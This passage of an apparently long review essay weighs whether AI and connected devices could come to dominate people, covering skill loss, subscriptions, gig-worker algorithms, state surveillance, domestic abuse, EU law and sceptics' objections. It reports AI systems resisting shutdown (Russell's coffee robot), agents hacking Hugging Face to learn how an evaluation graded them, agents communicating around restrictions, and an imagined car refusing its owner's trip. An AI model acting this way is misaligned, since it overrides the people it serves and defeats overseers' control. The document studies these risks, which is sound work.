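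*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) also draws on a survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 uses of generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and their effort shifted from producing work to checking it. These results are self-reported and come from a single survey, so they cannot show that ability declined. People may also trust AI most with tasks that need little thought.

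### When losing a skill is no loss

Danaher accepts that people will lose some abilities but denies that this is always bad. For instance, when Danaher's bank began sorting customers' spending into categories and suggesting budgets, Danaher stopped keeping track mentally, surely got worse at it, and saved more money every month. The task was boring and valuable only for its result. Delegation may help most where people are short of money or time, because scarcity uses up attention. Danaher advises people to keep up a skill if they value the activity for its own sake or are likely to lose access to the assistant. But Danaher thinks people are rarely cut off completely, so practising for that may waste effort.

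This is a good answer to the claim that every lost skill is a harm, but a weaker answer to the loop. Danaher adds that someone who has become expert at living among such assistants might lose more than they gain by giving them up. Danaher sees this as a reason to relax about dependence, whereas believers in the loop would say it shows that leaving gets harder over time. Their disagreement is about whether the person will ever need to leave. The budgeting customer probably won't, and could return to a notebook if the bank's software failed. The family with the grandfather has more to lose in an outage and more to fear from a change of terms.

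Danaher also warns against a "narrative of helplessness", arguing that "we are not slaves to AI assistance" because no law or moral duty compels people to use it and they can judge for themselves whether the results make them happy. When Danaher wrote this in 2018, assistants mostly searched, scheduled and sent messages, and giving one up was easy. The point still holds for the family in its first year, but by the eighth year it holds only in the sense that nobody has forbidden them to leave.

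### What owners of smart devices report

For *Strangers in the Room* (2020), Seymour, Binns and colleagues surveyed 120 owners of connected home devices in the United Kingdom, twenty for each of six kinds of device, including thermostats, cameras and speakers with voice assistants. From the answers they identified eight things that make a device "smart", such as remote control, learning and delegation. They then interviewed 15 people who had used such devices. They laid out cards for the devices and their functions, and asked the interviewees which functions they would add or remove to ease their concerns.

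Delegating tasks to devices could either limit people's autonomy or support it. One man felt that handing tasks to a voice assistant might restrict his freedom to choose his dinner or what to watch on television. Another participant had a friend whose mother, who had early dementia, kept a sensor on her door. When the mother went to bed and left the door open, the friend got a phone alert at eleven at night, and a neighbour went round to shut it. Seymour and colleagues explain the difference with two ideas of liberty. The man wanted freedom from interference, while the sensor helped the mother run her own life at home. The same sensor could both help a person in this way and interfere with her life.

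The interviews also suggest why people may find it hard to give up connected devices. To deal with worries about data, participants reached for the card marked "connected" but hesitated, because without the connection the device lost what made it worth having. Many thought they had to either accept a device with all its functions or do without it. Some feared that a first purchase would tie them to one maker, for example because additional thermostats would only work with the system they already owned. Difficulties of this kind, which have nothing to do with skill, mattered most to the invented family.

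Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the participants mainly described worries and imagined situations. Nobody followed up years later to see whether they could still leave. The mother with the sensor did not speak for herself, and Seymour and colleagues caution that participants readily approved of devices for older people without thinking much about what older people might object to.

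### Krook's happy slaves

Krook imagines how this loop would end for an individual. The AI is smarter than people at nearly everything and acts in their best interests, so there is no misaligned goal to fix. People first let it choose songs and films, then ask it about their health, their legal problems and whom to date. As its advice improves, ignoring it becomes irrational because people who decide for themselves have worse lives. They can accept a worse life to keep their freedom, or obey the AI and become "something of a slave".

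One of Krook's examples is a connected device, the self-driving car. Insurance data show that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for injury, and some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car with a far more capable AI and instructions to prevent harm. Its owner wants to go to a best friend's birthday party on a wet evening, but the car refuses to set off because the roads are dangerous. Even if it is right about the roads, the owner has lost a decision that used to be theirs, because the car can prevent the trip, whereas an adviser could only recommend against it.

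Krook compares this future to the "happy slave" of American pro-slavery writing. Defenders of slavery in the South claimed that enslaved people were content and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Douglass's reply doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it shows that observers were wrong about how enslaved people felt and leaves open the case of people who really are content.

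A larger problem with the comparison to enslavement is that the AI in Krook's scenario serves the person it directs, so one of the defining features of enslavement is missing. Krook's other comparison, with conservatorship, is closer. A court that finds an adult unable to manage their own affairs can give a guardian power over their money and daily life, supposedly for their own good. The singer Britney Spears lived under such an arrangement from 2008 to 2021 while recording and touring. But a conservatorship starts with a court order, whereas nobody has to obey a film recommendation. Krook gets from recommendation to compulsion by assuming that institutions will come to prefer AI decisions and resist human ones. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover people who drive themselves. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which concerns society more than the individual.

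Krook also describes a tipping point after which people no longer control their own lives, but doesn't explain how to recognise it. If nothing could make up for any loss of autonomy, even hiring an accountant would do irreparable harm. If only the total loss matters, we would need to know which decisions count and how many a person can give up before reaching that point. The invented family's tipping point depended on how hard it was to opt out, which outsiders could have estimated from prices, contracts and care needs.

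### Would a friendly AI still be a master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), without claiming that people would be unhappy or lose their skills. He starts from Pettit's idea that domination is exposure to another's unchecked power. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligent AI "friendly", so that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", because even a friendly AI would have unchecked power over people.

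Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI, even if it interfered only in their interests and asked them first what they wanted. In Sparrow's view, freedom requires not only that a government justify its use of power to its citizens but also that they be able to stop it if the justification fails, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough, because people's safety would still depend on what it wanted. It would have to be unable to act against them. Sparrow admits that an all-powerful AI whose goodwill is permanently guaranteed stretches republican intuitions about freedom to their limits.

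The argument depends on whether people can take back the power they gave. Sparrow assumes that they cannot, because writers on superintelligence generally expect such an AI to defeat any attempt to restrain it. But by Sparrow's own test, people who can take the power back are not subordinated. Andrea does not become Bob's pet when he holds the key to her drinks cupboard on terms she controls. Similarly, a family is not its heating agent's pet if it can replace the agent in an hour.

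The family in its eighth year falls between these two cases, because it can withdraw the power but would lose a lot by doing so. Suppose leaving would cost the family the equivalent of £10,000. Whoever controls the agent can then raise the price or worsen the service by nearly that much before the family would be better off leaving. Within that margin, only law and good will check the power. The exit cost is therefore a rough measure of how far the family is dominated, and Sparrow's conclusion becomes a matter of degree. Making it easier to leave would also reduce the domination without making the AI less capable.

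A society could also find it hard to take back control from automated systems, even if each household could do so on its own. One family can leave an automated electricity tariff and pay a little more. If every home left on the same winter evening, a grid that relied on software to spread out demand might not cope.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems cannot work without them. The paper argues that people underestimate this second kind of influence because they have never seen it disappear.

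In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere, along with the influence it brings. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. If that happened, rising wages would reassure workers while they still had the power to object.

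The argument about culture is that AI could remove a limit on how harmful beliefs can become. Ideas have always needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, such beliefs could survive and spread anyway. Avoiding AI would also become harder, because anyone who did so would miss much of what others were talking about and might be shut out of some activities, much as people without lawyers now struggle to deal with the courts.

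States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments tend to answer less to the public. AI profits could have the same effect. A government that used connected devices to automate surveillance and weapons would also need fewer people who might refuse an order, and this is the devices' most important role in the argument. Oil revenue does not always make governments less accountable. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil.

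In this account, firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that do not, even though no AI seeks power. Pressure in one system, such as the economy, adds to pressure in others, such as government. A remedy in one system can also create a weakness in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

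Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, as in Bales's incapacitation, they can no longer obtain enough land or energy to meet their basic needs. Neither outcome much resembles slavery, because nobody needs people's work.

The weakest part of the argument is that it requires AI to replace people in nearly every role, including physical ones, where Davidson and Hadshar expect human labour to remain useful for some time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible incentives and propose ways to measure the process, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, but they do not measure how far it has gone.

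### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios described by Krook, by Kulveit and colleagues, and by others for leaving out resistance. In these scenarios, each loss of influence leads to the next, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Film and television writers in the United States struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

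Jedlička identifies several sources of opposition. People who lose jobs or status can organise, and today's threatened workers include skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it, which they call reactance. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so a loss of influence in one need not spread to all. Even the expectation of powerful AI could provoke what Jedlička calls a social singularity, a conflict large enough to change how companies build and use AI.

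This is a serious objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Resistance reduces the number of further tasks that each delegated task brings with it, so the loop may settle well short of full disempowerment. The objection is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated policing could stop protests early. Jedlička replies that they mention open conflict only in passing.

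The historical cases are also mixed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and the machines stayed. Jedlička's example of Britain's railway gauge, standardized by law in 1846, supports the loop, because such choices become hard to reverse once companies have built around them. Jedlička makes no forecast and allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

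Reactance is especially limited in the home, because people must first feel that they are losing a freedom. A factory worker who loses a job to a machine knows what has happened and can find others in the same position. The invented family felt no such loss in its seventh year and was grateful for the help. When the subscription price later doubled, the family complained about the price rather than the loss of freedom.

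Like a strike in the warehouse, a tax revolt works only while somebody needs what people are withholding. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what gives people influence, resistance across society is most effective early on, when most people are still benefiting and have little reason to resist. Jedlička's case for optimism would be stronger with examples of people who organised against a technology they liked.

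## The case that the rulers would be the people who own or run the devices

The invented family first thought about leaving its heating agent when the subscription doubled. The company that ran the agent, not an AI, set that price, and it could charge so much because the family could no longer manage without its software. In the third version of the claim, this is the general pattern. Whoever controls a connected device's software controls the device, and that is often someone other than the user. Makers, lenders, employers, states and abusive partners can therefore subordinate people through devices, even if no AI ever develops a goal of its own.

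This version assumes the least of the three. It requires only that the devices have reach and that a person or organisation is willing to use it. The AI need not have unintended goals, an incentive to seek power or a resistance to being switched off.

### How control of the software becomes control of a person

A connected device periodically checks its maker's server for new software. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the device typically installs only software with the right signature. This keeps out intruders, but it also stops owners from installing their own software, so the maker has final control over what the device does. An update can add a function, remove one or disable the device altogether, sometimes by accident. Blake (2026) reports in *‘A big company actually making good’* that an update in July 2026 disabled some Philips Hue hubs, which control connected lights,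 and that the company offered free replacements. The company treated these customers well, but domination in Pettit's sense depends on the capacity to interfere, and a company that can disable its customers' hubs by mistake could also do it on purpose.

Subscriptions use the same channel. The maker's server records which functions each account has paid for, and any other function stays off, even if the customer already owns every part it needs. The maker can therefore change the price long after the sale, when the customer has built routines around the product and would lose the most by replacing it.

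Whoever controls the devices gains knowledge of people by measuring them continuously. *Internet of Behaviors* (Sun, Gan and colleagues, 2022) surveys a field that links data from connected devices to particular human behaviours, in order to predict what people will do and sometimes to change it. It presents this mainly as a convenience. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) gives a much darker account, in which companies record more about people's behaviour than they need to run a service, turn the surplus into predictions, and sell these to businesses that want to influence the same people. Steering people is the surest way to make the predictions come true, so the companies have a reason to move from watching people to nudging them.

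Zuboff's argument explains why companies collect so much data, but predicting what people will do is different from controlling it. A firm that knows when someone will want new running shoes cannot make them buy any. Measurement becomes a way to rule people mostly when someone attaches consequences to it. Gartner, a consultancy that Sun and colleagues cite, forecast in 2019 that digital tracking would have such consequences by 2023, influencing eligibility for benefits and services for 40 per cent of people worldwide.

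With an automatic penalty, that step happens without a human decision. Suppose a delivery company's app blocks any courier who has accepted fewer than 85 of the last 100 jobs offered. A courier with exactly 85 turns down a trip through a flooded street and drops to 84. The app stops offering the courier work before any manager has heard about the flood.

### What AI adds

The rule that blocked the courier could be written in one line of code and wouldn't need AI. AI matters because it can interpret what sensors record and deal with the people involved, both with little human labor.

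A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of footage a day. Watching it all would take 3,000 people, each watching one screen for eight hours, so nobody has watched most of it. An AI model can describe each clip in words, match faces to names and send a handful of clips to a single operator. It can process location records, messages and electricity use the same way. *The Gig Trap*, a 2025 report by Human Rights Watch, lists what employers already scan, including faces, badge swipes, keystrokes, driving patterns and rest times.

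AI can also send the warning, process the excuse and reject the appeal. Because these steps then take almost no staff time, an organisation can pursue every small offence instead of having to choose which ones are worth a clerk's time.

### Makers and lenders

Futurehome, a Norwegian company, sold a smart-home hub for a single payment. According to Rojas (2026), in *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee*, 38,000 households had one. It dimmed their lights, turned down their heating at night and delayed charging their cars until electricity was cheap. After the company went bankrupt in 2025, the same functions cost $117 a year, and thousands of owners were locked out. Gigaset shut down its servers in 2024 without letting customers pay to keep the service, which left its devices "completely inert", as Voronova (2024) puts it in *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices*.

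Whoever runs the servers can interfere with such a household almost at will. This is real domination, though it covers only a small part of life. A maker's reputation normally restrains it, but a bankrupt company has little reputation left to protect, and a customer would spend more on a lawyer than on the subscription. The household's best protection is that it can switch to another hub for a few hundred dollars and spend a weekend setting it up, which limits what the new owner can charge.

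Car lenders have a stronger hold. Some fit cars with a starter interrupt, which lets them remotely prevent the car from starting. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that about two million vehicles in the United States had one. When a mother in Las Vegas needed to take her daughter to an emergency room with a high fever, her van wouldn't start. She was three days late with a payment, and the lender had disabled it. Before such devices, a lender had to send a driver and a tow truck, so it had a reason to overlook a three-day delay.

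The borrower had agreed to the contract but, unlike Andrea with her drinks cupboard, had not set its terms. Someone with poor credit usually accepts the terms offered, and can get out of the contract only by paying off the loan or giving up the car. Contract and consumer law limit what the lender may do, but a court would not have heard the case in time to get the girl to hospital.

### Workers managed by software

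Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) cites World Bank estimates that up to 435 million people earn money through labour platforms. For a driver or courier, the connected device is a phone. The platform uses it to measure where they are and how fast they work and to tell them where to go next, and can use it to end their income.

The best-documented case concerns Uber. In 2020 a French human rights league complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, Uber's system had, without human involvement, suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings and permanently removed some with low ratings. Uber told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that it had never automated permanent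 removals. It also says it dropped the policies years ago and will appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

The law did check Uber, but the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, and a driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for the ruling. Mistakes may also be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, which would be roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed. The answers are self-reported, and Human Rights Watch, which ran the survey and employs Simet and Bacciarelli, campaigns for stricter rules.

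Drivers in about a dozen countries told the same organisation that they accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. This is close to Pettit's picture of domination. The drivers accepted the rides because the company could punish them for refusing, even though it had not done so and might never have.

An algorithm can also penalise workers for withholding their labour. Simet and Bacciarelli write that a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo in 2020 because its system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The strikers in the imaginary warehouse had leverage because they could all take out their earpieces. If software quietly gave fewer shifts to anyone who did so, the next strike would be harder to organise.

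Italian prosecutors have gone furthest in treating such management as exploitation. Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they obtained judicial supervision of Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. Thirty-nine migrant workers gave evidence, and riders received an average of €2.50 per delivery. Glovo treats riders as self-employed, but the prosecutors argue that they are employees because an automated platform dictates their working conditions. The investigation concerns *caporalato*, a crime usually associated with gangmasters who supply labour to farms. Monaci reports in *Glovo under investigation for forced labour* that the decree covers 40,000 riders across Italy and that some were paid as much as 76.95 per cent below the poverty line. The decree is not a conviction, and the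 testimony of 39 workers cannot establish what all 40,000 riders experienced.

The judge who confirmed the supervision told the company to "introduce an algorithm" that would guarantee riders a lawful income, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo*. That instruction makes sense only if the company still controls its software. The riders' problem therefore came from a system that did what its operator wanted, and a court could order the operator to change it. Reuters' *Deliveroo's Italian arm to pay workers 40% more after labour exploitation probe* reports that Deliveroo's Italian arm, which a court placed under similar supervision, announced a 40 per cent pay rise in August. Glovo also announced a rise, but the prosecutor called it fictitious because the company deducted three hours out of every ten, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The investigation into illegal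 labour recruitment*.

### States

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to enter shops, stations and offices. Sun and colleagues describe how the system recorded people's travel and contacts and gave each person a colour, which staff used to decide whom to restrict. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen depositors' savings, and in June 2022 depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Their codes turned red although they were not infected, and they could not move around the city. The local authorities later admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and they punished five officials.

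Five people had stopped a protest without sending police to the square. They did not need AI, because somebody changed the colours of the depositors' codes. Publicity and their superiors acted as a check on them, but the depositors had no right they could use to stop them. The depositors could not leave the system either. A resident can replace a hub or quit an app, but a person without a valid code could hardly travel or buy food.

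In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police use a more elaborate system. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phone searches, and tells officers whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that unusually high electricity use could bring someone under suspicion. The system interpreted everyone's data, which would have taken more officers than a police force could employ, but it still relied on officers to visit people in person.

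### Partners at home

Roux's example of a partner who turns on speakers and lights at night resembles reported cases. In 2018 an English court jailed a man for eleven months after he listened to his estranged wife through the wall-mounted tablet that controlled the lights, heating and alarm in her home. That year the *New York Times* described women whose air conditioning switched itself off and whose front-door codes kept changing.

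When connected home devices are used for domestic abuse, the abuser is usually the person who installed them and holds the account. The law forbids harassment, but a victim first has to show that a person, rather than a fault, changed the temperature. Removing the devices is inexpensive, but it may tell a violent partner that the victim is resisting or planning to leave, which can put the victim in physical danger. A £150 thermostat can therefore be part of a more severe domination than a lender's hold over a car, because the person with the password may be a violent partner.

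### Which cases come near enslavement?

Nobody held the hub owners or the borrower captive or made them work. The depositors were confined, but not for their labor. A partner who locks someone in and makes them work would be enslaving them, and connected locks could help the partner do it, but the cases above involve harassment and spying.

Delivery riders do work for someone else's profit, and the Italian decree accuses Glovo of exploiting their "state of need", but they can still stop working without anyone coming after them. Quitting can be much harder for migrants, even when nobody is holding them. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who had returned to Bangladesh and Nepal after working for platforms in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait. If a migrant's right to stay depends on the job, a blocked account can mean leaving the country in debt.

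Xinjiang is the closest example. In 2022 Tomoya Obokata, the United Nations' special rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery, found it reasonable to conclude that forced labour had taken place there. He added that some instances might amount to enslavement, and listed excessive surveillance among the powers used over workers. China denies this. Cameras and phones made the system harder to evade, but internment and the threat of violence kept people in it, and a state with enough guards could have done the same without the devices.

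### Is this a threat from AI?

Critics of this version of the argument can accept every case above and still object that these abuses are not new. Landlords changed locks, foremen docked wages and secret police kept files long before connected devices existed. On this view, the remedy is to apply ordinary law to the people responsible, and talk of AI ruling people distracts from them. Zhengzhou and the English stalking case support the objection, since neither depended on AI.

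Proponents reply that rulers used to need many other people, who sometimes refused. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of some sixteen million. On the night of 9 November that year, a crowd pressed against the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge, could not get clear orders and opened the barrier. A connected gate with a face-recognition camera would have stayed shut until someone with the password opened it. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument more generally about soldiers and officials.

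How much this changes depends on how many people a ruler could do without. Uber's system shows that software can already dismiss people without human help. Physical coercion still needs people. In Xinjiang, software chose the suspects, but officers detained them. Automated systems also need engineers, who may refuse as Jäger did, although a few dozen engineers are easier to select and reward than 91,000 policemen. The need for human cooperation was never a reliable protection, because most of the 91,000 did their jobs for years. The reply is therefore right that AI could remove a check on rulers, but that check was weaker than the story of the Berlin crossing suggests. The reply also applies much more to states and large employers than to makers of devices such as light bulbs.

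### Two European laws

If the danger is unchecked power, the obvious remedy is to add checks and make it easier to leave. The European Union is trying to do both through legislation.

The Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, mostly concerns users' ability to leave a provider. It gives users of connected products a right to the data the products generate and lets them have it sent to another company, such as an independent repairer. The invented family could take its heating records to a rival, so the new agent would not have to spend a winter learning. But the family would still have to replace the controls and the lock, which made up most of the bill. Access to data also does not restore a hub whose maker has turned off the server.

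The Act may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut companies' compliance costs. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026), a critical account, says that the position protects trade secrets and weakens privacy. Strong trade-secret protection would help makers who want to keep device data to themselves.

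The purpose of the Platform Work Directive of 2024 is to add checks. As Simet and Bacciarelli explain, it presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems are used to evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Workers can also contest decisions, and platforms must consult their representatives before changing the systems. In Pettit's terms, these rules make the company's power less arbitrary but leave it largely intact. The courier who refused the flooded street could still lose work, but a person would first have to hear the reason for the refusal. The directive covers only platforms, so it doesn't protect a warehouse employee whose shifts are set by an algorithm.

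Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. The law firm Littler notes that Spain and Belgium already had their own presumption of employment. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by the start of the month. Until these countries implement the directive, couriers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Germany's upper house has also asked for a rule requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this rule because a platform that hires through subcontractors can keep control of the app while another firm carries the duties of an employer.

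## The case against the threat

Sceptics can accept that lenders, platforms and governments abuse people through connected devices and still deny that the devices themselves could ever rule anyone. Much of their case would hold however capable AI became, but AI's progress up to the end of 2026 has badly undermined the parts that assume it will stay weak.

### Devices have no desires

The best-known objection, made by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that intelligence helps a system reach goals but does not supply them. Animals try to survive because natural selection weeded out those that did not, and AI systems have no such history. Even among animals, intelligence often occurs without an urge to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly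 live alone. People easily assume that an intelligent machine would want rank because our own ancestors were violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain it.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, traces part of the confusion to the word "goal". People use it both for the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and include staying alive, and for the narrow targets that engineers give to software. "Deception" also has two meanings. A moth with misleading wing patterns benefits because the trick helps spread its genes. A deployed language model gains nothing when somebody believes its false statement, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive.

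But a machine can do harm without any desire, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a simpler example, a robot that scores one point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. It scores 0.99 on average if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. A program that always picks the higher score will press the button, although its calculation includes no fear of death or wish to dominate. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave out a penalty for hurting people, and that designers could correct the objective when problems appeared. Russell answered that companies already deploy systems with badly chosen objectives.

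Elephants show that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance. This defeats the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine, however capable, will want to rule. It does not show that a machine with a badly chosen goal would be safe, or that engineers will build AI systems as harmless as elephants.

*Instrumental succession* makes a narrower objection about the evidence. It accepts the theory that many goals give a system reason to preserve itself, but attributes reported cases of self-preservation to imitation of human behaviour in the training data. An AI system that locked a person in a room would do the same harm under either explanation, but the explanation matters for prevention. Different training data might remove an imitated habit, whereas a system that worked out the advantages of survival for itself could develop the same behaviour again.

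Boudry also accepts that real drives could evolve if AI systems copied themselves in the wild for millions of generations, so he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that the danger is closer and invokes the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. Although the two sides largely agree on the ban, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power.

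### Objections that need AI to stay weak

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe go much further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can engineer a machine that surpasses human intelligence (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher*, 2022). Thomson's interview about the book, *Where there's no will, there's no way* (2023), covers their related argument that a machine can have nothing like a human will, because all AI consists of algorithms and therefore of applied mathematics.

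Russell's robot has no will either, so the thesis about the will offers little reassurance even if it is true. The thesis about intelligence would offer more, but it looks much weaker now than it did in 2022, when Smith and Landgrebe regarded all working software as far from anything resembling human capacities. Four years later, AI agents were breaking into companies' computer systems without being instructed to. Fjelland's title, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, separates the question of intelligence from the question of power. A system might do great damage with only a few abilities and control of the right equipment.

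In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) and co-author Nobel Suhendra argue that the usual fear assumes a machine general enough to overpower everyone yet too literal to notice that its instructions have become absurd. A chess engine is that literal, but it can only play chess. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would stop and question the order, as a sensible employee would. They call language models "plot extenders", which carry on a story already in progress and cannot step outside it. In their view, the recent break-ins show the limits of AI's generality.

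This explains some failures well, but it is not very reassuring, because a system too limited to question its orders can still carry them out, and Archer and Suhendra themselves think that AI poses risks. The contradiction also disappears if a system can understand an order without caring about its purpose. A tax evader may understand what Parliament intended, and a more capable AI could likewise recognise that its makers would object to a plan and carry it out anyway.

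### Thousands of makers and no single network

Rival makers and incompatible products make it hard for anyone to rule a town through its connected devices. Boudry, drawing on the researcher Eric Drexler, makes a similar point about AI. What looks like a single AI system may be dozens of specialised models that each run only briefly, with no lasting entity behind them to act as ruler.

However, devices with different brand names can depend on the same companies and software. Many use computing power rented from the same few cloud companies. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, it disrupted doorbells, voice assistants and heated mattresses. Tuya, a Chinese company, supplies the software and servers for devices sold under thousands of brand names. Voice assistants and AI agents also connect products that could not otherwise work together. If one AI model runs in a million homes,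 any flaw in it is present in all of them.

An attacker doesn't need a common standard either. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders from many makers by trying about sixty factory-set combinations of username and password. It formed them into a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that an attacker commands. That October, the botnet's traffic made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many people. But an attacker can flood a website with traffic without knowing what each hijacked device does. Locking a town's doors would require the right commands for every kind of lock, although an AI that writes software could shorten that work.

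AI agents can also act together without forming a single lasting entity. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In another case, agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. All of these agents belonged to one company, so the cases provide little evidence of whether agents from rival companies would cooperate.

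Fragmentation makes central control harder but not impossible. The objection is accurate today, because no person or program controls most connected devices. Its strength depends more on the market than on AI's abilities, and it weakens slightly whenever a household puts all its devices under one assistant.

### What would a superior machine do with slaves?

People kept slaves for their labour, but a system able to defeat the world's armies could presumably build machines that work day and night, never fall ill and need no guards. People would also be an expensive source of power. Someone doing steady manual work delivers about 75 watts, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. A British household pays roughly 15p for that much electricity, far less than it costs to feed the worker.

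An AI might still need people to do physical work until it had enough robots, but that would give it a reason to subordinate them only until then, and a more capable AI would reach that point sooner. Unlike most of the sceptics' arguments, this objection therefore gets stronger as AI improves.

Writers who expect the worst often imagine AI killing people rather than enslaving them. Prospect, a British magazine, describes *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI releases a bioweapon that kills most people, and armed drones kill the survivors. The idea is much older than modern AI. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel and decide to exterminate humanity. Fjelland quotes a robot leader who has concluded from history books that "it is necessary to kill and to dominate".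 The robots spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

The objection is a convincing argument against lasting enslavement by an AI, though the alternative to enslavement may be worse. It also doesn't rule out enslavement by other people. A delivery company may find a migrant on a bicycle cheaper than a robot for decades, and a ruler may want obedience for its own sake.

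### AI as a normal technology

People also adapt, pass laws and refuse to buy things. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) build this into a general account of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Researchers first invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then learn to use them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

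Narayanan and Kapoor point to about fifty uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as setting insurance prices. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because failures can have serious consequences. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They think their argument holds even for very capable systems, because these limits lie outside the AI and it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

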